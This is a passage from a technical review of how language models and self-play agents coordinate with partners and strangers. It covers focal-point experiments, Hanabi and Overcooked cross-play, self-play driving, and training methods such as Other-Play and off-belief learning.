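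However, the culture prompt both mentioned culture and named a human partner, while the ordinary "guess" and "coordinate" prompts described the partner as "another LLM" (large language model). A model that ignored human tastes under the ordinary prompts was not necessarily bad at predicting people, because it hadn't been told that a person was involved. Some of the improvement may come from naming a human partner rather than from mentioning culture, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

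Local knowledge could also mislead a model. Under the culture prompt, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. A similar shared fact led Schelling and his friends to the post office, but most people in Nottingham who were guessing a partner's choice chose 2000.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a problem closer to Schelling's lost friend. For 65 real cases of missing hikers, they showed a model a map centred on the point where the search began and asked it to predict where the person would be found. Prompts that directed the model to places likely to attract people barely helped overall, and the best one reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In 36 cases where the hiker had turned up near a feature such as a trail junction or a lake, that prompt cut the error from 2,580 metres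 to 2,410. But GPT-5.5 had selected those cases after seeing where the hiker was found, which rescuers would not know.

### Matching each other and matching people

A high coordination index means that the members of a group agree with each other, not that they would agree with anyone outside it. One Nottingham question asked people to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida. Models told to look for the option unlike the others almost always chose Ontario, the only one that is not a US state. These models scored 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as the people's 2.88, but a model that chose Ontario would not have matched the people who chose Florida.

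Aharon and colleagues also report scores within two families of models, again on the normalized scale and with the ordinary prompts:

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
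| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they went from picking to coordinating. The models' scores rose by 0.29 at most. Most of the models' agreement was already there when they had no partner to match, so it seems to come from having similar habits rather than from working out what a partner would do. (Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat the models in Nottingham even within a family, but these averages put Llama ahead.)

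Models from different companies may have similar habits too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found that their coordination rates all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. These results are only weak evidence about first meetings, because the coordination rate combines several repeated games. Models could see what had happened in earlier rounds, and in some games the players' interests conflicted.

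The most direct evidence on matches between people and models is a smaller comparison by Aharon and colleagues. They drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined. In the "coordinate" condition, with no special prompt, the combined group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

The combined score understates the problem, because it still includes pairs of people and pairs of model answers. If the combined group was half people, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two model answers a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Let *H*, *M* and *X* be the normalized indexes for those three kinds of pair. For Nottingham,

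¼*H* + ¼*M* + ½*X* ≈ 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31

*H* is 2.18. If the model agreed with itself at least as often as expected by chance, *M* is at least 1 and *X* is at most about 1.03. So a person and the model matched roughly as often as if one of them had chosen at random, or less often.

The culture prompt reduced the loss to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The prompt that recommended an unusual option removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham, as one would expect if it led the model to answers like Ontario. On the question about prizes, the same prompt made "win nothing", the odd one out, the models' top answer, although people had overwhelmingly chosen money.

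The human answers also come from about 50 people, at one time and in two places. A model that learned to match them perfectly might still fail to coordinate with people from other places or times, just as a Yale student from the 1950s might fail to meet someone today by waiting at Grand Central.

### Copies of the same model

Copies of one model should have the best chance of matching, since they have the same habits. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. They told each copy only that the other players were running the same model, and they rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken for coordination.

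They compared the result with an equilibrium baseline, *N*, the lowest joint payoff from any equilibrium in which the players all use the same strategy. If the copies' average joint payoff is *a*, the best possible is *O* and the worst is *W*, the score is

*s* = (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if it is lower.

In the game with two drivers, tossing coins succeeds half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. Copies that match 80% of the time score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores range from −1 for copies that never match to 1 for copies that always match.

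Two copies generally beat the baseline when they had to choose the same action. They could have done so without thinking about their partner, because a shared bias is enough to beat random choice, as with the identical doors.

In games where the players had to choose different actions, the same bias lowered scores. Several of the smaller models, including three of Google's Gemma models, scored below −0.5. They made the same choice so often that they came close to the worst possible result and would have done better choosing at random.

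Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models in the test, beat the baseline in nearly every kind of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven kinds, including the one where the players had to differ. Something must have distinguished the two copies in that game, because copies that independently choose the first of two actions with the same probability *p* differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would explain the result if each copy knew its number. However, they assume in their discussion that the copies had no such number.

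Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies of a model into two teams, with payoffs that depended on how many members of each team chose each action. One of these games rewarded both teams when similar shares of their members chose each action. When that game had two actions, the best models scored only 0.13, and most scored below the baseline. With three actions, nearly every model fell below the baseline in nearly every kind of team game.

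Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the third action makes it harder to predict how teammates will split up among the actions. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways, and among three actions in ten ways. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so these results come only from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Much stronger models might do better.

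## How training with copies creates private conventions

Language models approach a coordination problem with habits learned from human writing. Agents that learn a game from scratch by self-play have no such habits, so their conventions must come from that training.

Lewis's signalling game is small enough to follow the process step by step. States 1 and 2 are equally likely, the sender signals A or B, and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver then chooses action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2. At first the agents act almost at random, with small biases because the seed gives their networks slightly uneven starting values. Suppose the sender signals A 52% of the time in state 1 and 48% of the time in state 2.

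State 1 then has probability 0.52 after signal A, so action 1 earns slightly more than action 2. The receiver learns to choose action 1 more often after A and, for the same reason, action 2 more often after B. Suppose it makes each of these choices 60% of the time. In state 1, the sender earns 0.60 on average by sending A and 0.40 by sending B, so it sends A more often in that state. This makes A better evidence of state 1, which gives the receiver more reason to choose action 1. The two agents keep reinforcing each other until A always means state 1.

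With another seed, the first imbalance could have gone the other way, and A would have ended up meaning state 2. A sender and receiver from runs with opposite codes score 0 together. Over many runs, pairs of agents from different runs average about 1/2, which the receiver could have scored by ignoring the signals.

Hu and colleagues describe self-play as a search for the joint policy that maximizes *J*(*π¹*, *π²*), where both policies come from the same run. The formula doesn't include either policy's score with a stranger, so training doesn't favor a code that outsiders would understand over a private one.

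A code is also hard to change. If only the sender or only the receiver swaps A and B, the receiver chooses the wrong action every time. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, point out that the difficulty grows in larger games, because a signal's meaning depends on every situation in which the sender uses it. To improve a poor convention, the sender has to change its behavior in many situations, and the receiver has to change its responses at the same time. When a learning algorithm tries one unusual action at a time, that action usually does badly.

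### Hanabi

Bard and colleagues made their case with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each color. The team tries to build a stack in each color, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a color or rank and points out every card of that kind in another player's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores one token. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its stack, it is added to the stack. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

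The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the top score is 25. A team that loses all three lives scores 0.

Hints are too scarce for players to tell each other everything. The team starts with eight hint tokens, can earn up to 15 more from discards, and can use four more from completed stacks, for a maximum of 27 hints. There are 25 cards to play, and each hint gives only a color or a rank. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content.

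People work out what a hint means largely by asking why their partner chose it. If a player says "this card is red" early in the game, the partner can guess that it is a red 1 and play it, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Bard and colleagues call such plays "self-explaining", since a partner can work out the meaning without prior agreement. Self-play can also produce codes that nobody could work out this way.

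### One hint with two meanings

Hu and colleagues found such a code when they compared two agents trained separately with the same method. One used a hint about the fifth color to tell its partner to discard its first card, while the other took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

An invented hand shows what happens when they meet. Suppose that the fifth color is white and that the agent receiving the hint holds these cards:

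| Position | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card** | red 1 | blue 4 | white 3 | green 5 | yellow 2 |

The red stack has already reached 2, so the red 1 is useless. The blue stack has reached only 1, and the team has already discarded the other blue 4. The hinting agent hints white to get its partner to discard the red 1. Its own copy does so, which recovers the token used for the hint. The stranger plays the blue 4 instead. The team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0. The team also gets no token back, and without a blue 4 the blue stack can never go beyond 3, which puts two points out of reach.

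The hint's literal meaning is only that the third card is white. Neither agent's interpretation is about that card, so the stranger couldn't have found the intended meaning by thinking about the hint more carefully.

Separate runs can also easily diverge because the five colors are interchangeable under the rules. Swapping the colors in any code produces another code that scores the same. A code that gives each color its own meaning therefore has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equally good versions. If two runs found the same five meanings but assigned them to colors at random, they would have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing on all five.

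### From 24 points to 3

Hu and colleagues measured the drop in score with 12 agents trained by the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They trained four versions of the network with three seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, or 3.02 in cross-play without the worst agent. These figures date from 2020. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later methods score well in both self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

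A high self-play score did not reveal which agents had private codes. Hu and colleagues also trained agents with the same method plus the extra task of predicting whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Self-play rose by only 0.12 points, to 24.09, while cross-play rose much more, to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think the extra task encouraged agents to act on the literal meaning of the hints.

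Bard and colleagues had seen the same drop in scores a year earlier. They tested ten of their best two-player agents, all trained separately with the same method. Each agent scored at least 20 with its own copy, but they did far worse when paired with one another, and some scored almost nothing. One agent used color hints to mean that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colors to indicate which card to play.

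By contrast, agents trained with Rainbow, another of their learning methods, learned nearly the same strategy in every run. They mostly hinted ranks, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Rainbow agents could remember only the last action, which left them far fewer possible strategies. They also scored lower in self-play, at 20.64 with two players against 22.73 for the other method, although they had much less training. A limited memory may prevent elaborate private codes, but it probably also limits how well a team can play.

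### Unfamiliar situations

Agents can score lower in cross-play than in self-play for reasons other than incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists two. Some training runs may have produced weak agents. A new partner may also lead an agent into situations it never saw in training, and the agent may then fail even if the two agents' conventions don't conflict.

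The Button Game illustrates the problem of unfamiliar situations. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, the animal determines whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so Bob could answer correctly with any partner without an agreed code. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with partners they hadn't trained with, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

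The same question arises in Overcooked, a popular test that researchers adapted from a video game. In the standard version, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They fetch onions, put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to a delivery point. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward. They can see the whole kitchen and leave things on counters for each other to pick up. In some layouts they can get in each other's way, and in others each can reach only some of what the team needs.

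Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents on each of five original layouts. They then trained ten more, but this time they let agents from different runs play together, saved some of the situations that arose, and started later training games from those situations. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it had no chance to agree on a convention with the others.

| Original layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, added situations | Cross-play, added situations |
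|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts already had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, the extra situations removed nearly all of it, so incompatible conventions can't have been the main problem there. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the 118-point gap remained, and they themselves think this layout has two equally good strategies. Still, cross-play scores more than doubled there, so the earlier scores clearly overstated how much the agents disagreed about conventions.

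### Kitchens that need a code

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that strangers would have to work out a shared convention. Cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and there are several possible recipes. In the new layouts, only one cook can see which recipe the team has to make, so that cook has to communicate it to the other. The team can lose points for delivering the wrong dish.

There are three kinds of layout, each in two sizes. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the partner, but loses points for pressing it. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct, so strangers could try out a code and correct it as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot and rely on the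 partner to understand.

These are the averages for ten agents trained by ordinary self-play. The last column shows cross-play results for agents that also practised from the saved situations.

| OvercookedV2 layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, added situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded Coordination Simple** | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| **Grounded Coordination Ring** | 164 | −12 | −16 |
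| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple** | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide** | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| **Demo Cook Wide** | 195 | 40 | 60 |

In four of the six layouts, strangers on average scored below 0, the score for standing still. Recordings of the games show that pairs trained together used codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. These codes failed with strangers, so the cooks often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

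The extra situations helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple, so unfamiliarity probably caused much of the failure there. They made little difference in most of the other layouts, which is good evidence that those agents had incompatible codes. Results also varied widely between pairs, as you would expect if some pairs happened to share a code and others didn't.

In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the reward in self-play pushes agents towards a private code rather than leaving the choice of code to chance. The button works with any partner, but pressing it loses points. A trained partner can get the same information from an ingredient on a counter, without the penalty. An agent that earns as much as possible with its own copy will therefore learn not to press the button.

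None of the methods Gessler and colleagues tried, including Other-Play, closed the gap, but Chirra and colleagues' language-model agents have since come much closer.

### What a high cross-play score leaves open

Chirra and colleagues describe a high inter-seed score as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. If agents from different runs of the same method can't work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with anyone else. But they may work together only because they share the same code. Although Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents had nearly identical strategies across runs, the best of them did badly with agents trained by the other method.

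People differ from a self-play agent's training partners even more than agents trained with other seeds do. Hu and colleagues tested a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. When 20 members of a board game club each played one game with it, the average score was 9.15, even though the researchers let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. Testing with other seeds had revealed less than half of this drop from the self-play score.

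A program may not strictly need to score well with itself to score well with people, since people can adjust to an odd partner in ways that a fixed program can't. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected published scores for many Hanabi programs. One program with hand-written rules, designed for human partners, averaged 12.6 with itself and 15.0 with people. The scores come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a program can evidently do better with people than with itself.

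### Why driving looks easier

Self-play has worked much better with strangers in simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, without any recordings of human driving. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The agent beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

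The 17.5-year figure is a self-play score, because the same network controlled all the traffic. The benchmarks are better evidence about unfamiliar partners, but they didn't include live people either. The other vehicles followed programmed rules, in one benchmark along paths that human drivers had taken. They can brake for the car in front, but they can't hesitate, wave someone through or misunderstand a gesture.

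The training also left the agent fewer conventions to invent. Most importantly, the map shows which way each lane runs, and the reward favors driving in that direction. The two drivers who have to choose between left and right would have no problem if they could see arrows on the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained the agent on mirror images of their maps, which turn right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so it had to use the map rather than habit to tell which side was correct. The reward also penalizes running red lights, so the agent didn't have to invent a meaning for red.

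The researchers made private codes unreliable too. Each simulated driver had its own mixture of priorities, so some were cautious and others ran red lights or even drove against the traffic. Drivers couldn't see one another's priorities or destinations. Up to 5% of them occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The researchers wanted to train a defensive driver that could stay safe without others' cooperation. In Hanabi self-play, by contrast, an agent can count on its partner to understand every hint.

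Driving also requires less signalling. A Hanabi player knows nothing about its own cards except what its partner conveys, while a driver can see where nearby cars are and how fast they are moving. The simulated drivers also didn't share a goal in the strict sense, since each earned its own reward for reaching its own destination. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' result shows that self-play can produce robust behavior in traffic, but it doesn't solve the problem in Hanabi. They didn't remove these features one at a time, so nobody can tell from their experiment which mattered most.

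Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving agents by a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no penalty for ignoring stop signs. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations on one of the same benchmarks. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, and in another 24% the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. The other 14% were dangerous failures to stop. The agents had mostly learned to give way, because they lost points for collisions, but not to stop at an empty junction, which people do by convention.

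Deciding who goes first could still be a problem. Sometimes the Tartu agent pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither moved, like the two people blocking each other in a corridor. The agent scored about 30 out of 100 on a benchmark where the one it was modelled on, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, scored 93. The Tartu agent was also about a tenth of the size and had much less driving experience, so its failures don't show what self-play would produce at full scale.

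Other driving researchers think the problem remains at any scale. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behavior one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people". Eugene Vinitsky worked on both that paper and the 2025 driving result. The 2026 method adds 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play and rewards agents for staying close to it. The resulting agents coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not trained on, but a recorded driver can't react to a car that does something strange.

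## Training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions

Recordings of people can steer self-play towards conventions that people already follow. But many tasks have no such recordings, and agents from different designers may have to work together with no person involved. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change self-play itself so that agents no longer benefit from a private code.

### The lever game

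Hu and colleagues introduced their method, Other-Play, with a game for two strangers. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players have no shared names for the levers, so they can tell the levers apart only by payoff.

| Plan that both players follow | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
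|---|---|---|
| **Pull any of the ten levers at random** | 1/10 | 0.099 |
| **Pull one of the 1.0 levers at random** | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| **Pull the 0.9 lever** | 1 | 0.9 |

Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense even with little confidence that the other player will pull it too. If a stranger pulls it with probability *q*, pulling it earns 0.9*q* on average, while pulling a 1.0 lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore better whenever *q* is above about 0.11.

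Self-play never leads agents to pull the 0.9 lever, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the 1.0 levers and earn more. Training an agent specifically to partner with self-play agents doesn't help either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such an agent would pull the 1.0 levers at random, since self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever. The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the other agent's designer has also prepared that agent to play with strangers.

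### Shuffling the labels

Other-Play leads agents to the 0.9 lever by shuffling labels during training. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry. If Φ is the set of all symmetries, Other-Play searches for the joint policy with the highest value of

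*J*ₒₚ(*π*) = average over all *φ* in Φ of *J*(*π¹*, *φ*(*π²*))

where *φ*(*π²*) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Suppose both agents have learned to pull the third lever, which pays 1.0. After a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average reward is 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that pulls it still earns 0.9.

To train this way, a designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every game and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm. The designer has to know the game's symmetries beforehand.

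Shuffling can't help when every good option has an equally good symmetric counterpart. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of the road game, so "both left", "both right" and tossing coins all average 1/2 under Other-Play. Drivers need another option that has no counterpart. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Slowing down takes a little longer, but it has no counterpart.

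In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play by shuffling the five colors. They added it to the Simplified Action Decoder, both with and without the extra task of predicting which cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Simplified Action Decoder** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

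Other-Play barely lowered scores in self-play and greatly improved them in cross-play. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while those with larger networks developed more varied strategies. Some private codes remained. For example, one agent used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colors doesn't remove this code because the hint means the same thing whatever its color.

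The 20 board game club members averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent, playing one game with each. Teams lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the Other-Play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2. The test was small, and the two agents came from different training set-ups, so the shuffling may not explain the whole difference. A higher score also doesn't mean that people liked the agent.

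### What the designers still have to agree on

Hu and colleagues argued that if designers can agree on a training method but share no labels, Other-Play is the best choice. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that Other-Play has only one best solution in each game.

In their counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. Other-Play agents have to pick at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a second match. If they mismatch, they pick at random again. Either plan averages 0.5 over the two rounds when both agents follow it, but if one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, they average −0.5. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same objection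 to "stick with what worked". In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play learned the two plans about equally often.

Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-break for Other-Play in which each designer trains several policies, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The function can be a neural network with random settings, provided every designer uses the same settings. The researchers proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for designers who share no labels.

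They did not consider this a satisfying solution, because agreeing on random settings is as arbitrary as agreeing to keep left, and the purpose of zero-shot coordination was to do without such agreements. They concluded that the problem should be redefined so that designers may share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague.

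Sometimes no tie-break gives a sensible answer. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in the last round, unrelated to the earlier rounds. Other-Play agents use this difference to decide which of them should change levers after a mismatch, though the extra task gives no reason to choose either player over the other. The researchers would prefer that both players pick at random again, but Other-Play doesn't learn this because picking at random scores lower.

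Even Other-Play depends on designers agreeing to use it. For example, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing when paired with a self-play agent that pulls a 1.0 lever. The agreement may not have to be very detailed, though. In the Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues, Other-Play agents from different versions of the program did about as well together as agents from the same version.

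### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. It limits what an agent can read into its partner's past moves:

1. Choose a fixed base policy, *π₀*, usually one that picks actions at random.
2. Whenever an agent has to act, estimate the hidden state as if *π₀* had made all the moves so far.
3. Train a new policy, *π₁*, to choose the action that earns the most if everyone follows *π₁* from then on.
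4. Use *π₁* as the base policy for the next level, and repeat.

In symbols, an agent that has seen the history *τⁱ* values its position at

*V*(*τⁱ*) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *τⁱ*, *π₀*) *V^π₁*(*τ*)

where the sum runs over every full history *τ* that fits what the agent has seen. The probabilities of the possible pasts come from *π₀*, and the value of the future comes from *π₁*.

If *π₀* acts at random, its moves reveal nothing about what it knows. The rules still guarantee that a card hinted as green is green, but the hint is no evidence that the card is playable. An agent that learns from this base policy therefore uses grounded play, acting only on the literal information in its partner's moves.

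Hu and colleagues proved that the method produces a unique policy in games where players take turns. On the last move, the value of each action depends only on the estimate of the hidden state, which *π₀* fixes. This settles the last move, which settles the one before it, and so on back to the start. If two actions are equally good, the policy gives them equal probability, so chance differences between runs can't grow into a convention.

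The proof doesn't cover simultaneous moves. In the road game there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can end at either "both left" or "both right". A designer can have the players move one after the other in training and hide the earlier move, but the order may then affect the policy.

### Cat and Dog

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share all payoffs. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each with probability 1/2, and a wall blocks Bob's view. She can turn on a light or leave it off without penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob then either guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or passes for 0.5.

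| What happens | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| **Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly** | 10 |
| **Alice uses the light and Bob reads it the wrong way round** | −10 |
| **Alice uses the light and Bob passes** | 0.5 |
| **Alice ends the game** | 1 |
| **Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees** | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Pairs trained in self-play scored 10 by using the light as a code. "On" meant cat in about half of the runs and dog in the others, so when agents from different runs were paired, they averaged about 0.

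With off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had used it at random, so he still considers the animal equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he passes for 0.5. Alice therefore learns that using the light will earn 0.5, ending the game will earn 1, and removing the wall will earn 5 because Bob can trust what he sees, so she removes the wall. The agents learned this plan in all ten runs, and they earned 5 with strangers as well as with their own copies.

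Level-k reasoning doesn't find the plan, because a level-1 player also expects the partner's future moves to be random. Alice would gain nothing by showing the animal to a partner who ignores it, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. At higher levels, the agents learned arbitrary codes for the light.

A code is worth using if the partner is likely enough to share it. If Bob always guesses and reads the light as Alice intends with probability *q*, using the light earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 3/4. If Alice and Bob are strangers with no reason to prefer either code, *q* is 1/2. Language models often use the light anyway, and Hayler and colleagues found that pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

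### Adding conventions one level at a time

Off-belief learning makes it possible to measure how much conventions help in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues tested agents trained at each level of the method with copies of themselves, with agents from other training runs, and with a program trained to imitate people's games on a board game website.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
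|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| **Level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent scored nearly 21 points without any conventions. It was certain of the color and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. The level-2 agent interprets hints as if a level-1 agent had given them. Level-1 agents hint to pass on useful facts, so a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Moving from level 1 to level 2 added about 2.5 points, both in self-play and in games with the human imitator.

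Later levels added much less, and the conventions they introduced didn't suit every partner. Hu and colleagues tested their agents with one partner that mostly gave rank hints and another that mostly gave color hints. Between levels 2 and 4, the average score with the color-hinting partner rose from 18.74 to 21.78, but with the rank-hinting partner it fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Other-Play agents did very well with the rank-hinting partner, which was also trained by Other-Play, but scored only 4.05 with the color-hinting one.

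Hu and colleagues thought that the higher levels might also resemble human play more closely. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tests this by comparing how often the cards people play fail with how often they should fail if players knew only what the rules tell them. If cards fail less often than expected, players must be getting extra information from conventions. On the conventions that people and the agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

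Off-belief learning also needs a good simulator that can start from any position. Cui, Hu and colleagues explain in *Off-Team Learning* that the program first trains a neural network on games played by the base policy to guess a player's hidden cards. At every step of training, it draws a possible hand from this network, tries the agent's move in that imagined position and learns from the reward. This is possible with a Hanabi simulator but not on a real street, which can't be set to an arbitrary position.

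The network's guesses about hands become less reliable when the new policy reaches positions that the base policy rarely reached. Cui and colleagues made Hanabi harder by allowing only two lives and removing the check for impossible hands. The network then guessed a possible hand in only about 83% of steps. When they also trained it on positions from the new policy's games, the figure rose above 99.5%.

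### Keeping agents unpredictable while they learn

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that changing one setting in ordinary self-play can work as well as these specialized methods. Training programs often give agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are, so that they keep exploring. The setting, *α*, controls the size of this bonus. With the bonus, an agent does best by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*α*), where *Q* is the reward it expects from that action.

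Suppose one driver in the road game goes left 52% of the time. The other driver earns 0.52 on average by going left and 0.48 by going right. If *α* is 0.1, the other driver goes left about 60% of the time, and the small bias grows into a convention. If *α* is 1, the other driver goes left only about 51% of the time, and the bias dies out.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every game that can be described as a Dec-POMDP has a threshold for *α* above which training always ends at the same policy, whatever the starting point. This policy treats symmetric options alike without anyone having to list the symmetries. The proof applies to an idealized learner that calculates the effect of every change exactly and adjusts its policy in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to prove the result for ordinary noisy training, but the researchers found a mistake and now call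 that claim a conjecture.

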